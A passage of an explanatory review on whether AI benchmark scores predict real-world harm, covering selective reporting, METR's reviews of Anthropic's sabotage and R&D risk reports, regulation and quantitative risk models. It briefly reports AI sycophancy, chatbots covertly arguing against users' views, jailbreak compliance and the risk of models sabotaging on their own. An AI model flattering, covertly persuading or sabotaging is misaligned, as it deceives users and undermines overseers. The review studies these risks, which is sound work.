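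For some criteria, the link to harm is unclear. The chatbots encouraged the user to continue or resume the conversation all but 1.7% of the time. This encouragement might make a lonely teenager more dependent, but it might also get a patient to mention a symptom they had left out. The persuasion experiment is another reason to be cautious about inferring harm from bad behaviour, because secretly arguing against a user's views is clearly bad, yet eight weeks of it had little measurable effect.

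The failure rates also don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. They don't settle the states' claims about teenagers either, because the tests used the models without the safeguards of a finished product such as ChatGPT for Teens, and some of the differences between age groups are very small. For example, chatbots claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults, a difference of three conversations out of 30.

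Scores like these are easier to defend when they compare two versions of the same model. If OpenAI had run a sycophancy test on GPT-4o before and after the April update, a sharp drop in the score would have given its uneasy testers quantitative evidence to weigh against users' approval, even though nobody could have predicted how many people the update would hurt.

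## What companies choose to test and publish

OpenAI didn't test GPT-4o for sycophancy before the April 2025 update, and no rule required it to. For every model, developers decide what to test, which tools to give the model, what result would worry them and how much of this to publish. The published scores can therefore be a poor guide to impact even if each one is accurate.

### Publishing the most flattering results

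Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the difference between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of four points. Each developer runs the same 20 benchmarks and publishes the five on which its own model compares best. Each model will then seem to be about five points ahead of the other. No fixed discount can correct this, because which model looks better depends on whose announcement the buyer reads.

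*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records which benchmarks 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Across 139 releases, the developers highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

Even the popular benchmarks allow few comparisons between releases. AIME 2025, a set of maths contest problems, appeared in 46.8% of releases, more than any other benchmark. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random releases would both report it about 22% of the time. For the tenth most common benchmark, the figure would be 6%.

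Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others put it under reasoning or the abilities of agents, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Known errors don't seem to stop developers from citing a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found came after that report.

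Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone created ten. Developers can design tests that suit their own models, but they don't always do so. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, ranked an Anthropic model first in 2025.

None of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' study covered safety or bias, but the study left out the longer technical documents where developers usually put such results. It is good evidence of what companies advertise, but it can't show which tests they ran and didn't publish.

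### Gaps in reporting on social effects

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scores how much detail each one gives on seven topics, such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 means no evaluation, and 3 means enough detail to understand the result.

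Developers scored an average of 0.77 when they reported on their own models, and outsiders scored 2.64. Part of this difference arises because Reuel and colleagues included an outside study only if it covered one of the topics, but gave a developer a 0 for ignoring a topic. Developers' reporting still has large gaps. Only 8% of their release reports covered the working conditions of data workers, a topic outsiders can learn little about without the developer's help.

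Reporting on environmental costs fell from an average of 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models in the same quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report these costs but had stopped doing so. Bias reporting has also declined since the early years, but recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the study.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Some gaps have more innocent causes, such as too few staff or no good way to measure privacy risks. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. But if companies leave out results because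 they are bad, the published record will make models look safer than they are.

The study measures how much developers disclose, not the quality of their tests. It deliberately excludes effects that depend on how people use a model, such as inequality or loss of trust. A developer could score 3 on every topic without showing that its tests predict any effect on people.

### Tuning to a well-known test

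When buyers watch a benchmark, developers have a reason to raise their scores on it in ways that may not help elsewhere. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. The score was real, but few customers would pay that much for answers to their own questions.

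Tuning is hard for outsiders to prove because developers rarely publish their training choices. Mercor found that models score much lower on its extended version of GDPval than on the public tasks. This may be a sign of tuning, but harder tasks could also explain the drop. Tuning harms prediction most when some models are tuned more than others, because a heavily tuned model can then outscore better ones.

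### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, but that run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

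Astra's 70.3% is the score to compare with those of other models given the same help. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points higher. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would wrongly suggest that Astra does better on that setup. To tell which model is better with tailored help, we would need a Fable score from a setup adapted to Anthropic's models.

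The 100% figure measures what Astra can achieve when people build suitable software around it. This figure is more useful for judging a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker could also build such software. It may also suit a large company that plans to do the same. The 70.3% is probably more relevant to a small firm that uses a model as it comes. Neither figure measures how much of the firm's work Astra would complete.

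Differences between testers can also be larger than differences between models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous version. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 with the previous version. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but taken at face value, the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Google DeepMind raised its own model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

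### Scores without a threshold

A test score serves as a prediction that could be proved wrong only if the developer says beforehand what result would change its mind. A critical review in 2025 of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that the companies mostly failed to support their claims that their models weren't too dangerous. Its main complaint was that they published scores and a conclusion with little reasoning to connect them.

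OpenAI published four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or beat experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why these scores put o3 below that line. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying how people would do on them. Anthropic set numerical thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on.

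When a company doesn't say how much help its models' test scores imply, it's hard to learn from later evidence. The Active Site trial found that models from mid-2025 had little measurable effect on whether novices completed laboratory work. The result can't confirm or refute OpenAI's judgment about o3, because OpenAI gave no such estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, has since the early company frameworks tried to explain the reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes several ways to argue that a model is safe enough:

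- It scores lower than a model that the developer has already judged safe.
- It lacks a skill that experts think attackers need.
- Novices who use it still fail a simulation of the attack.

The criticism applies only partly to the first argument, which does not depend on an exact threshold. The argument does depend on the benchmark ranking models correctly by risk and on the judgment about the older model being right. The simulation is the only one of the three that measures what a model does for people, but it is the slowest.

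### Outside reviews of the companies' reasoning

Developers have also let outsiders check their arguments. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. The most detailed public record concerns Anthropic, which gave METR unredacted drafts of its risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that its models posed very little risk of taking harmful actions on their own.

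METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been mixed. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly. But in May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

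Thresholds can also be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close Anthropic was to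 the factor-of-two threshold, so the public had little chance of noticing.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company rushing to release a model will tend to find reasons for an exception.

### What access to Anthropic added

METR conducted its largest review inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

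METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

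Access to models that Anthropic hadn't released improved this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included.

METR could also test explanations that the scores alone can't distinguish. It is confident that faster growth in computing didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic had already credited human researchers for an earlier jump in its models' abilities, but said it couldn't publish the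 details, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

Access didn't settle how far the benchmarks themselves can mislead. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis.

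### What redaction withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need this material to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers know that the public case is incomplete.

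METR's independence also had limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Access may be improving, since *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a broader arrangement for safety reviews in October.

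The redactions have caused a political dispute in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, saying the missing information could help other developers move faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the information didn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

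Anthropic's reason is serious, because faster progress at rival companies could increase the risks that METR was studying. But it is a much weaker argument against sharing a confidential copy than against publishing.

### No shared record of outcomes

The main estimate in METR's report is about benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how those scores relate to broader real-world ability. Publishing the full report would still not show whether the scores predict effects outside Anthropic.

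Testing that link would require outcome data, preferably from several companies. A single company can compare its own models over time, but scores and use both tend to rise whether or not they are linked. For the 146 benchmarks that only one developer highlighted in 2025, the published scores allow only comparisons between that developer's own models.

AI companies hold much of the data needed to check whether test scores predict real-world impact, including how many people use each model, which tasks they give it and often whether they come back. In a rare published attempt to match scores with something outside a test, OpenAI compared GDPval gains with growth in business use. Because OpenAI used its own models, benchmark and customers, the comparison doesn't show whether GDPval would also identify which company's model helps a business most.

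### What the law requires in December 2026

The main laws on advanced AI require some testing or disclosure, but none makes a developer show that its test scores predict real-world effects.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Evaluate models that pose systemic risks, using state-of-the-art methods |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Follow more detailed standards for evaluations |
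| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Unknown |

The EU relies on benchmarks more than the others do. As Eriksson and colleagues explain, regulators can use them under the EU AI Act to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and benchmarks are also meant to inform the Act's requirements on accuracy and security. Besides scores, regulators can consider how many people and businesses use a model.

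The code of practice comes closest to requiring predictive validity. It calls for signatories to run evaluations with external validity, which roughly means results should carry over to how the model behaves outside the test. That would rule out some of the weakest tests. But a model can behave as its developer predicted and still have an unexpected effect, because the effect also depends on what users do with its answers.

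SB 53 makes some omissions harder by requiring large developers to publish something about a new frontier model's catastrophic risks when they release it in California. But developers still choose the tests, and they can redact trade secrets. At the federal level, the companies' recent promise to hire auditors is voluntary.

The EU Act and SB 53 also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports could supply part of the missing record of outcomes, but they will cover only severe harms, and the laws don't require anyone to compare the reports with the same models' pre-release scores.

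### The case for flexibility

Developers have good reasons not to want a fixed set of compulsory tests. Every developer would have an incentive to tune its models to the tests, and any danger they missed would go unnoticed at every company.

Fixed tests also go out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. Eight months later Astra scored 100%, so a law that had adopted the test in spring would have relied on a solved benchmark by winter. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers typically respond by creating harder variants, and that new abilities such as operating a computer may need entirely new tests. It argues that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects the evidence to the conclusion about safety.

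Publishing a test in full can also be dangerous. An attacker might learn from a detailed biology evaluation which steps are hardest and which model helps most with them.

These are strong arguments against making everyone run the same public tests, but they don't justify the other gaps. A developer can keep its biology questions secret and still say before testing what score would make it add safeguards. It can also replace its benchmarks every year and keep the scores comparable by running the old and new ones on a few of the same models. A record of what happened after release doesn't become outdated the way benchmarks do, because researchers can compare it with any later test of the same model.

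## Risk models that turn benchmark scores into expected harm

When a company publishes a test score and a verdict with little reasoning in between, outsiders can't tell which step to dispute. A risk model puts numbers on the steps between a benchmark score and an estimate of harm, such as dollars lost per year. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus about what those methods are.

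### Six steps from a score to a loss

One of the most detailed proposals comes from SaferAI, a research group whose staff also helped write the workshop paper. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a harm scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split the scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
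3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Assign a benchmark to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by drawing values at random many times.

For attacks by people, the basic formula is

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

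The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances for each essential step, because the attack fails if any of them fails. Some steps can succeed in more than one way. For example, an intruder might gain extra access rights by exploiting a flaw (a 50% chance) or by stealing a password (40%). If the two are independent, the step succeeds 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time.

Step 5 links the test to harm. Typically, an expert imagines a model that solves a certain coding task more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder, then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to develop a certain type of malware. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

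In step 6, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a curve fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a spread of possible losses.

### Ransomware attacks on small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one it documents most fully, criminal gangs break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a public-facing application, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

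Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, ten such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year. An attack has nine steps that can fail, and the most likely values for their success rates range from 50% to 90%. Multiplying the nine rates gives a 6.4% chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the yearly loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million. SaferAI tested whether reviewers would notice mistakes in such baseline figures by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

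The AI estimates depend on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them, and a model has to detect, exploit or fix each flaw. Murray and colleagues use BountyBench to estimate the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for most of the rest.

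"Current" scores in the table date from October 2025, when the best results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturated" means AI can reliably do even the hardest tasks.

| | No AI | Current scores | Saturated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
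| Product of these most likely values | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |
| Peak of the simulated yearly losses | – | $103m | $196m |
| 5th to 95th percentile | – | $8.8m to $1.75bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

The $103 million and $196 million are modes, the values where the simulated results cluster most densely, rather than medians or averages. The $102 million for a world without AI comes from simple multiplication, and the same multiplication at current scores gives about $260 million. Comparing the $102 million with the $103 million mode could therefore wrongly suggest that AI had made no difference.

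The simulated peak is lower because several of the estimates being multiplied together have long lower tails, and a single low value reduces the whole product. For example, the most likely success rate for running malicious code on the victim's system is 61%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below 10%.

### Why the range matters more than the peak

The peak less than doubles between current and saturated scores, while the range at current scores spans a factor of about 200. A decision based on the peak could easily be wrong. Suppose a regulator limits expected loss to $500 million a year. Both peaks are far below that, but expected loss is an average, which a few enormous losses can pull well above the peak. A lognormal curve (a standard shape for skewed data) drawn through the published percentiles has an average of about $450 million at current scores and $780 million at saturation.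 These averages are rough because the simulated losses don't follow the curve exactly, but they would put saturated models over the limit.

Although the two ranges overlap heavily, the direction of the change may be much more certain than its size in dollars. If Murray and colleagues underestimated the number of gangs, they probably did so at both levels of ability, which would change both loss estimates but leave their ratio about the same. The published percentiles can't confirm that the direction is more certain, because they don't show how often losses rose when the same expert's answers supplied both estimates.

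Small errors also compound. If the experts overestimate each of the nine success rates by 5%, the chance of a successful attack comes out 55% too high.

### Experts played by a language model

The "experts" behind these ranges were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to play a cybersecurity specialist with a different background. SaferAI also recruited nine human experts, but only for this scenario, because each had to give 50 estimates with reasons in each of two rounds. For the other eight, one human expert checked the language model's figures for implausible values.

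The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human panel's answers imply a much larger increase in total losses from AI than the simulated panel's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, so the published range probably understates how much real experts disagree.

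Some of the simulated experts' answers were inconsistent. The prompt described an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one, yet the estimated risk sometimes fell as the task got harder. In two of the nine scenarios, the results imply that current AI reduces expected losses. One reason the simulated experts gave is that unreliable tools might slow down skilled attackers. The reduction is also partly an artefact, because they often gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which removed some of the largest possible losses and lowered the average.

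Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They argue that a language model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much cheaper and faster. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that language models may have absorbed enough technical knowledge to give useful probability estimates. But agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when nobody knows whether the experts are right.

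### Failure rate × prevalence × severity

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simpler formula that doesn't need a panel:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × real-world prevalence × severity.

Most benchmarks measure how often a model fails, but not how severe the failures are. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

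Including prevalence can change which model looks safer. The AIR 2024 benchmark measures how often models refuse harmful requests. Across four of its categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% on average and Meta's small Llama 3 model refused 83%. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions, 5.9% of requests were for sexual content and only about 1% fell into the other three categories combined. Opus refused 69% of the benchmark's sexual requests and Llama refused 80%. Weighted by the WildChat shares, Opus would comply with about 20 harmful requests per 1,000 requests of all kinds and Llama with about 14, which makes Llama look safer. Almost all the difference comes from sexual content, much of which may do little damage, so a fair comparison also needs the severity term.

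Yu and colleagues work through a copyright example for a platform with 1,000 users who each send ten messages a day. In another benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6% of copyright-related requests that used a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around its safety training.

| Step | Input | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 × 10 × 365 | 3.65 million |
| Jailbreak attempts | 1% | 36,500 |
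| Model failures | 0.6% | 219 |
| Failures that lead to legal costs | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Typical damages | $31,591 | about $13,800 |

Yu and colleagues round the inputs to rough powers of ten and get about $10,000.

The 1% is the share of messages that contain a jailbreak attempt for any purpose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable estimate of how many of these attempts concern copyright. The expected cost falls to about $690 if one in 20 does, or to $6,900 if half do. Any error in the prevalence estimate causes a proportional error in the expected cost, which a more precise benchmark can't reduce.

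An error in the prevalence figure mostly affects the size of the estimated harm rather than the ranking of models. When two models on the same platform are compared, prevalence cancels out, so a model with half the failure rate has half the expected harm whatever the true prevalence is. The error can change the ranking when a calculation adds up several kinds of harm, as the comparison of Opus and Llama does, or when a model with weak safeguards attracts more people who want to misuse it.

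The other inputs have problems too. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which represents a typical award, but calculating an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If awards are lognormal with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the formula's result rises to nearly $180,000. The 0.2% is the ratio of copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, which people send about material they have found. Copyright holders will never see most private chatbot replies, so the true rate may be far lower. The formula also estimates the platform's legal costs, which may be very different from what authors lose.

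Yu and colleagues present the figure as an illustration and invite others to substitute their own values. The formula is useful for this because it shows which assumption to change.

A more recent example, about American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice, shows how much the number of users can affect estimates of harm. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time on scenarios involving a suicide attempt. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's total "potential-harm burden" is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, but they assume that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol does better per conversation. The total may help a regulator decide which company to examine first, but the rate per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

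### Missing skills and changing behaviour

SaferAI's method ties each factor to just one of two benchmarks, and some of the matches are poor. It uses Cybench to estimate how well a gang negotiates a ransom, partly because the benchmark's cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the gang could encrypt the files. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits this step and that ransom size probably has little to do with either. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, the team says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. The team is working on adding simulated networks, incident records and other evidence.

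Armadin's agents have already beaten every public hacking benchmark, so the saturated column may describe today's models better than the current column does. The method also can't measure any improvement beyond saturation.

A commenter on the summary raised the more basic objection that a formula multiplying separate estimates leaves out how attackers and defenders react. If attacks become very profitable, more gangs will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. The commenter would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they could take these reactions into account.

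Either reaction could be as large as the effect of AI itself. In the table, AI at current scores raises the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 11%. Defenders could cancel that increase by cutting the success rate of one of the nine steps by about 42%, for example by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. But if the success rate doubled and that drew in 50% more gangs, losses would triple instead of doubling.

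SaferAI's team agrees that using static risk models is a serious drawback. The team left AI-assisted defence out of the first version because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. It also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and says a later version could multiply the result by the chance that they get past the safeguards.

But the team doubts that asking for a single total would be better. Experts told the team that narrow questions were easier to answer, and each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. A total also doesn't show which step to defend. The commenter replied that experts who agree on the narrow questions may still disagree about how to combine them, so the formula SaferAI chose can hide that disagreement. That seems right, and the team says it doesn't know whether the benefit of narrow questions remains after the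 answers are multiplied together. It would like to try both approaches and use the broad estimates to calibrate the detailed ones.

### Checking the estimates against outcomes

The baseline has passed one rough check. Without AI, the ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues think roughly 3,000 people work in such gangs, and scaling up to that number gives $600 million, reasonably close to one estimate of worldwide ransom payments in 2024, $813 million. However, the 3,000 is also an assumption, and the check doesn't test the effect of AI. The top of the simulated range looks less plausible. At current scores, the 95th percentile for ransoms alone is $374 million, or 46% of the estimated 2024 world total, from a single type of attack on smaller companies.

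Risk estimates are even harder to check in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity panels can use decades of incident records, while biology panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* faced this problem when they estimated the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities.

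Murray and colleagues want to get better evidence by registering predictions of how much AI will help participants before cybersecurity uplift trials begin. A result far from the prediction would show that the estimates need to change. This is a good plan, but many of the predicted effects are small. The most likely success rate for getting into a company's systems rises from 60% without AI to 66% with AI at current benchmark scores. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 940 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting the predicted rise to 77% when the benchmark is saturated would take only about 120 per group, so trials with the strongest available models would be much more informative.

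A trial can't show how many gangs will form or how much their victims will pay. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating these with data from companies that track attacks. They expect the number of double-extortion attacks per gang, in which the gang both steals and encrypts data, to rise noticeably once AI saturates BountyBench. In their table, the most likely number of attempts per gang rises only from 215 to 250, so they would need to commit in advance to a figure for the expected rise. Even so, a rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because models and criminal tactics are changing at the same time. They recommend recording the abilities of the best open and closed models at each date, since attackers can use both. The attack data are also incomplete, because victims often keep quiet and gangs rarely publicize their failures.

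## Proposals to measure effects in use and to share the results

Risk modelers have to infer harm from test scores because good records of how AI affects people are rare. Several groups propose collecting such records directly by measuring people's abilities before and after they use AI, watching agents attempt real tasks, and pooling what developers know about use and accidents.

### Capability after use minus capability before

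In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, published in May 2026, Ishani Mondal and Shweta Bhardwaj of the University of Maryland collect 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. In each, a system did well on its usual measure but disappointed in practice. They blame three kinds of mistake:

- **Wrong proxy.** A US healthcare algorithm used patients' costs as a sign of how much care they needed. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
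- **Short time frame.** The mental-health chatbot Woebot reduced symptoms over two to three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots found only weak evidence of a lasting benefit.
- **Averages that hide groups.** Personalized teaching software can raise the average score while students who started behind gain much less.

Mondal and Bhardwaj would instead measure utility, which they define as

utility = capability after use − capability before use.

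We could give two trainee programmers, one who uses AI and one who never does, 100 bugs to fix, then 100 similar ones six months later.

| Bugs fixed out of 100 | At the start | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee using an AI assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Same trainee working alone | 50 | 45 |
| Similar trainee who never uses AI | 50 | 60 |

At the start, the assistant's utility is 30 bugs. The lasting change in the trainee's own ability is −5. But the other trainee improved by 10 over the same period, so the first trainee's ability may be 15 lower than it would have been without the assistant.

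Mondal and Bhardwaj allow "before" to mean either the person's ability before they first used the AI or their unaided ability at the time of the test. Under the second definition, the assistant's utility rises from 30 to 35 over the six months, but only because the trainee has become worse at working alone. An evaluator should therefore report utility under both definitions.

In this procedure, a company lists who will be affected by a system, chooses outcomes for each group and registers the plan before adopting the system. It then compares people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, and follows them over time, which can take months or years. METR's experience suggests that many programmers will refuse to go without AI for that long.

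Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the results with an imaginary company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports a benchmark score of 89%. The assistant's utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. If 70% of the affected staff are senior, 20% junior and 10% in security, the average is +0.17. With a 40-40-20 split, it is −0.06. Only the mix of staff differs between the two cases, so a buyer needs the figure for each group.

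Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest saving time by simulating users with language models. In their example, a simulation takes nine days to predict a loss of skill that would otherwise take about a year to observe. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, however, simulated patients did not predict where real people failed. Mondal and Bhardwaj recognize this danger and would first check simulations against data from real users. They also argue that the harms in their 28 cases far exceed the cost of a proper evaluation, but they don't estimate either amount.

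The cases can't show how common such failures are, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them as examples of failure. Finding 28 failures among 30 deployments would be far more worrying than finding 28 among 30,000. About ten of the cases concern systems that are not generative AI, such as hospital heart alarms and COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. One case is an argument, based on memory research from 2006 and 2011, that AI summaries plausibly weaken learning, and doesn't describe a deployment. The collection is good evidence that these mistakes happen, but weak evidence about current models.

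### Open-world evaluations

Another approach is to test AI agents on a few long, messy tasks, often with real services or customers, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a puzzle that blocks automated visitors to a website. Researchers then study the log of everything the agent did.

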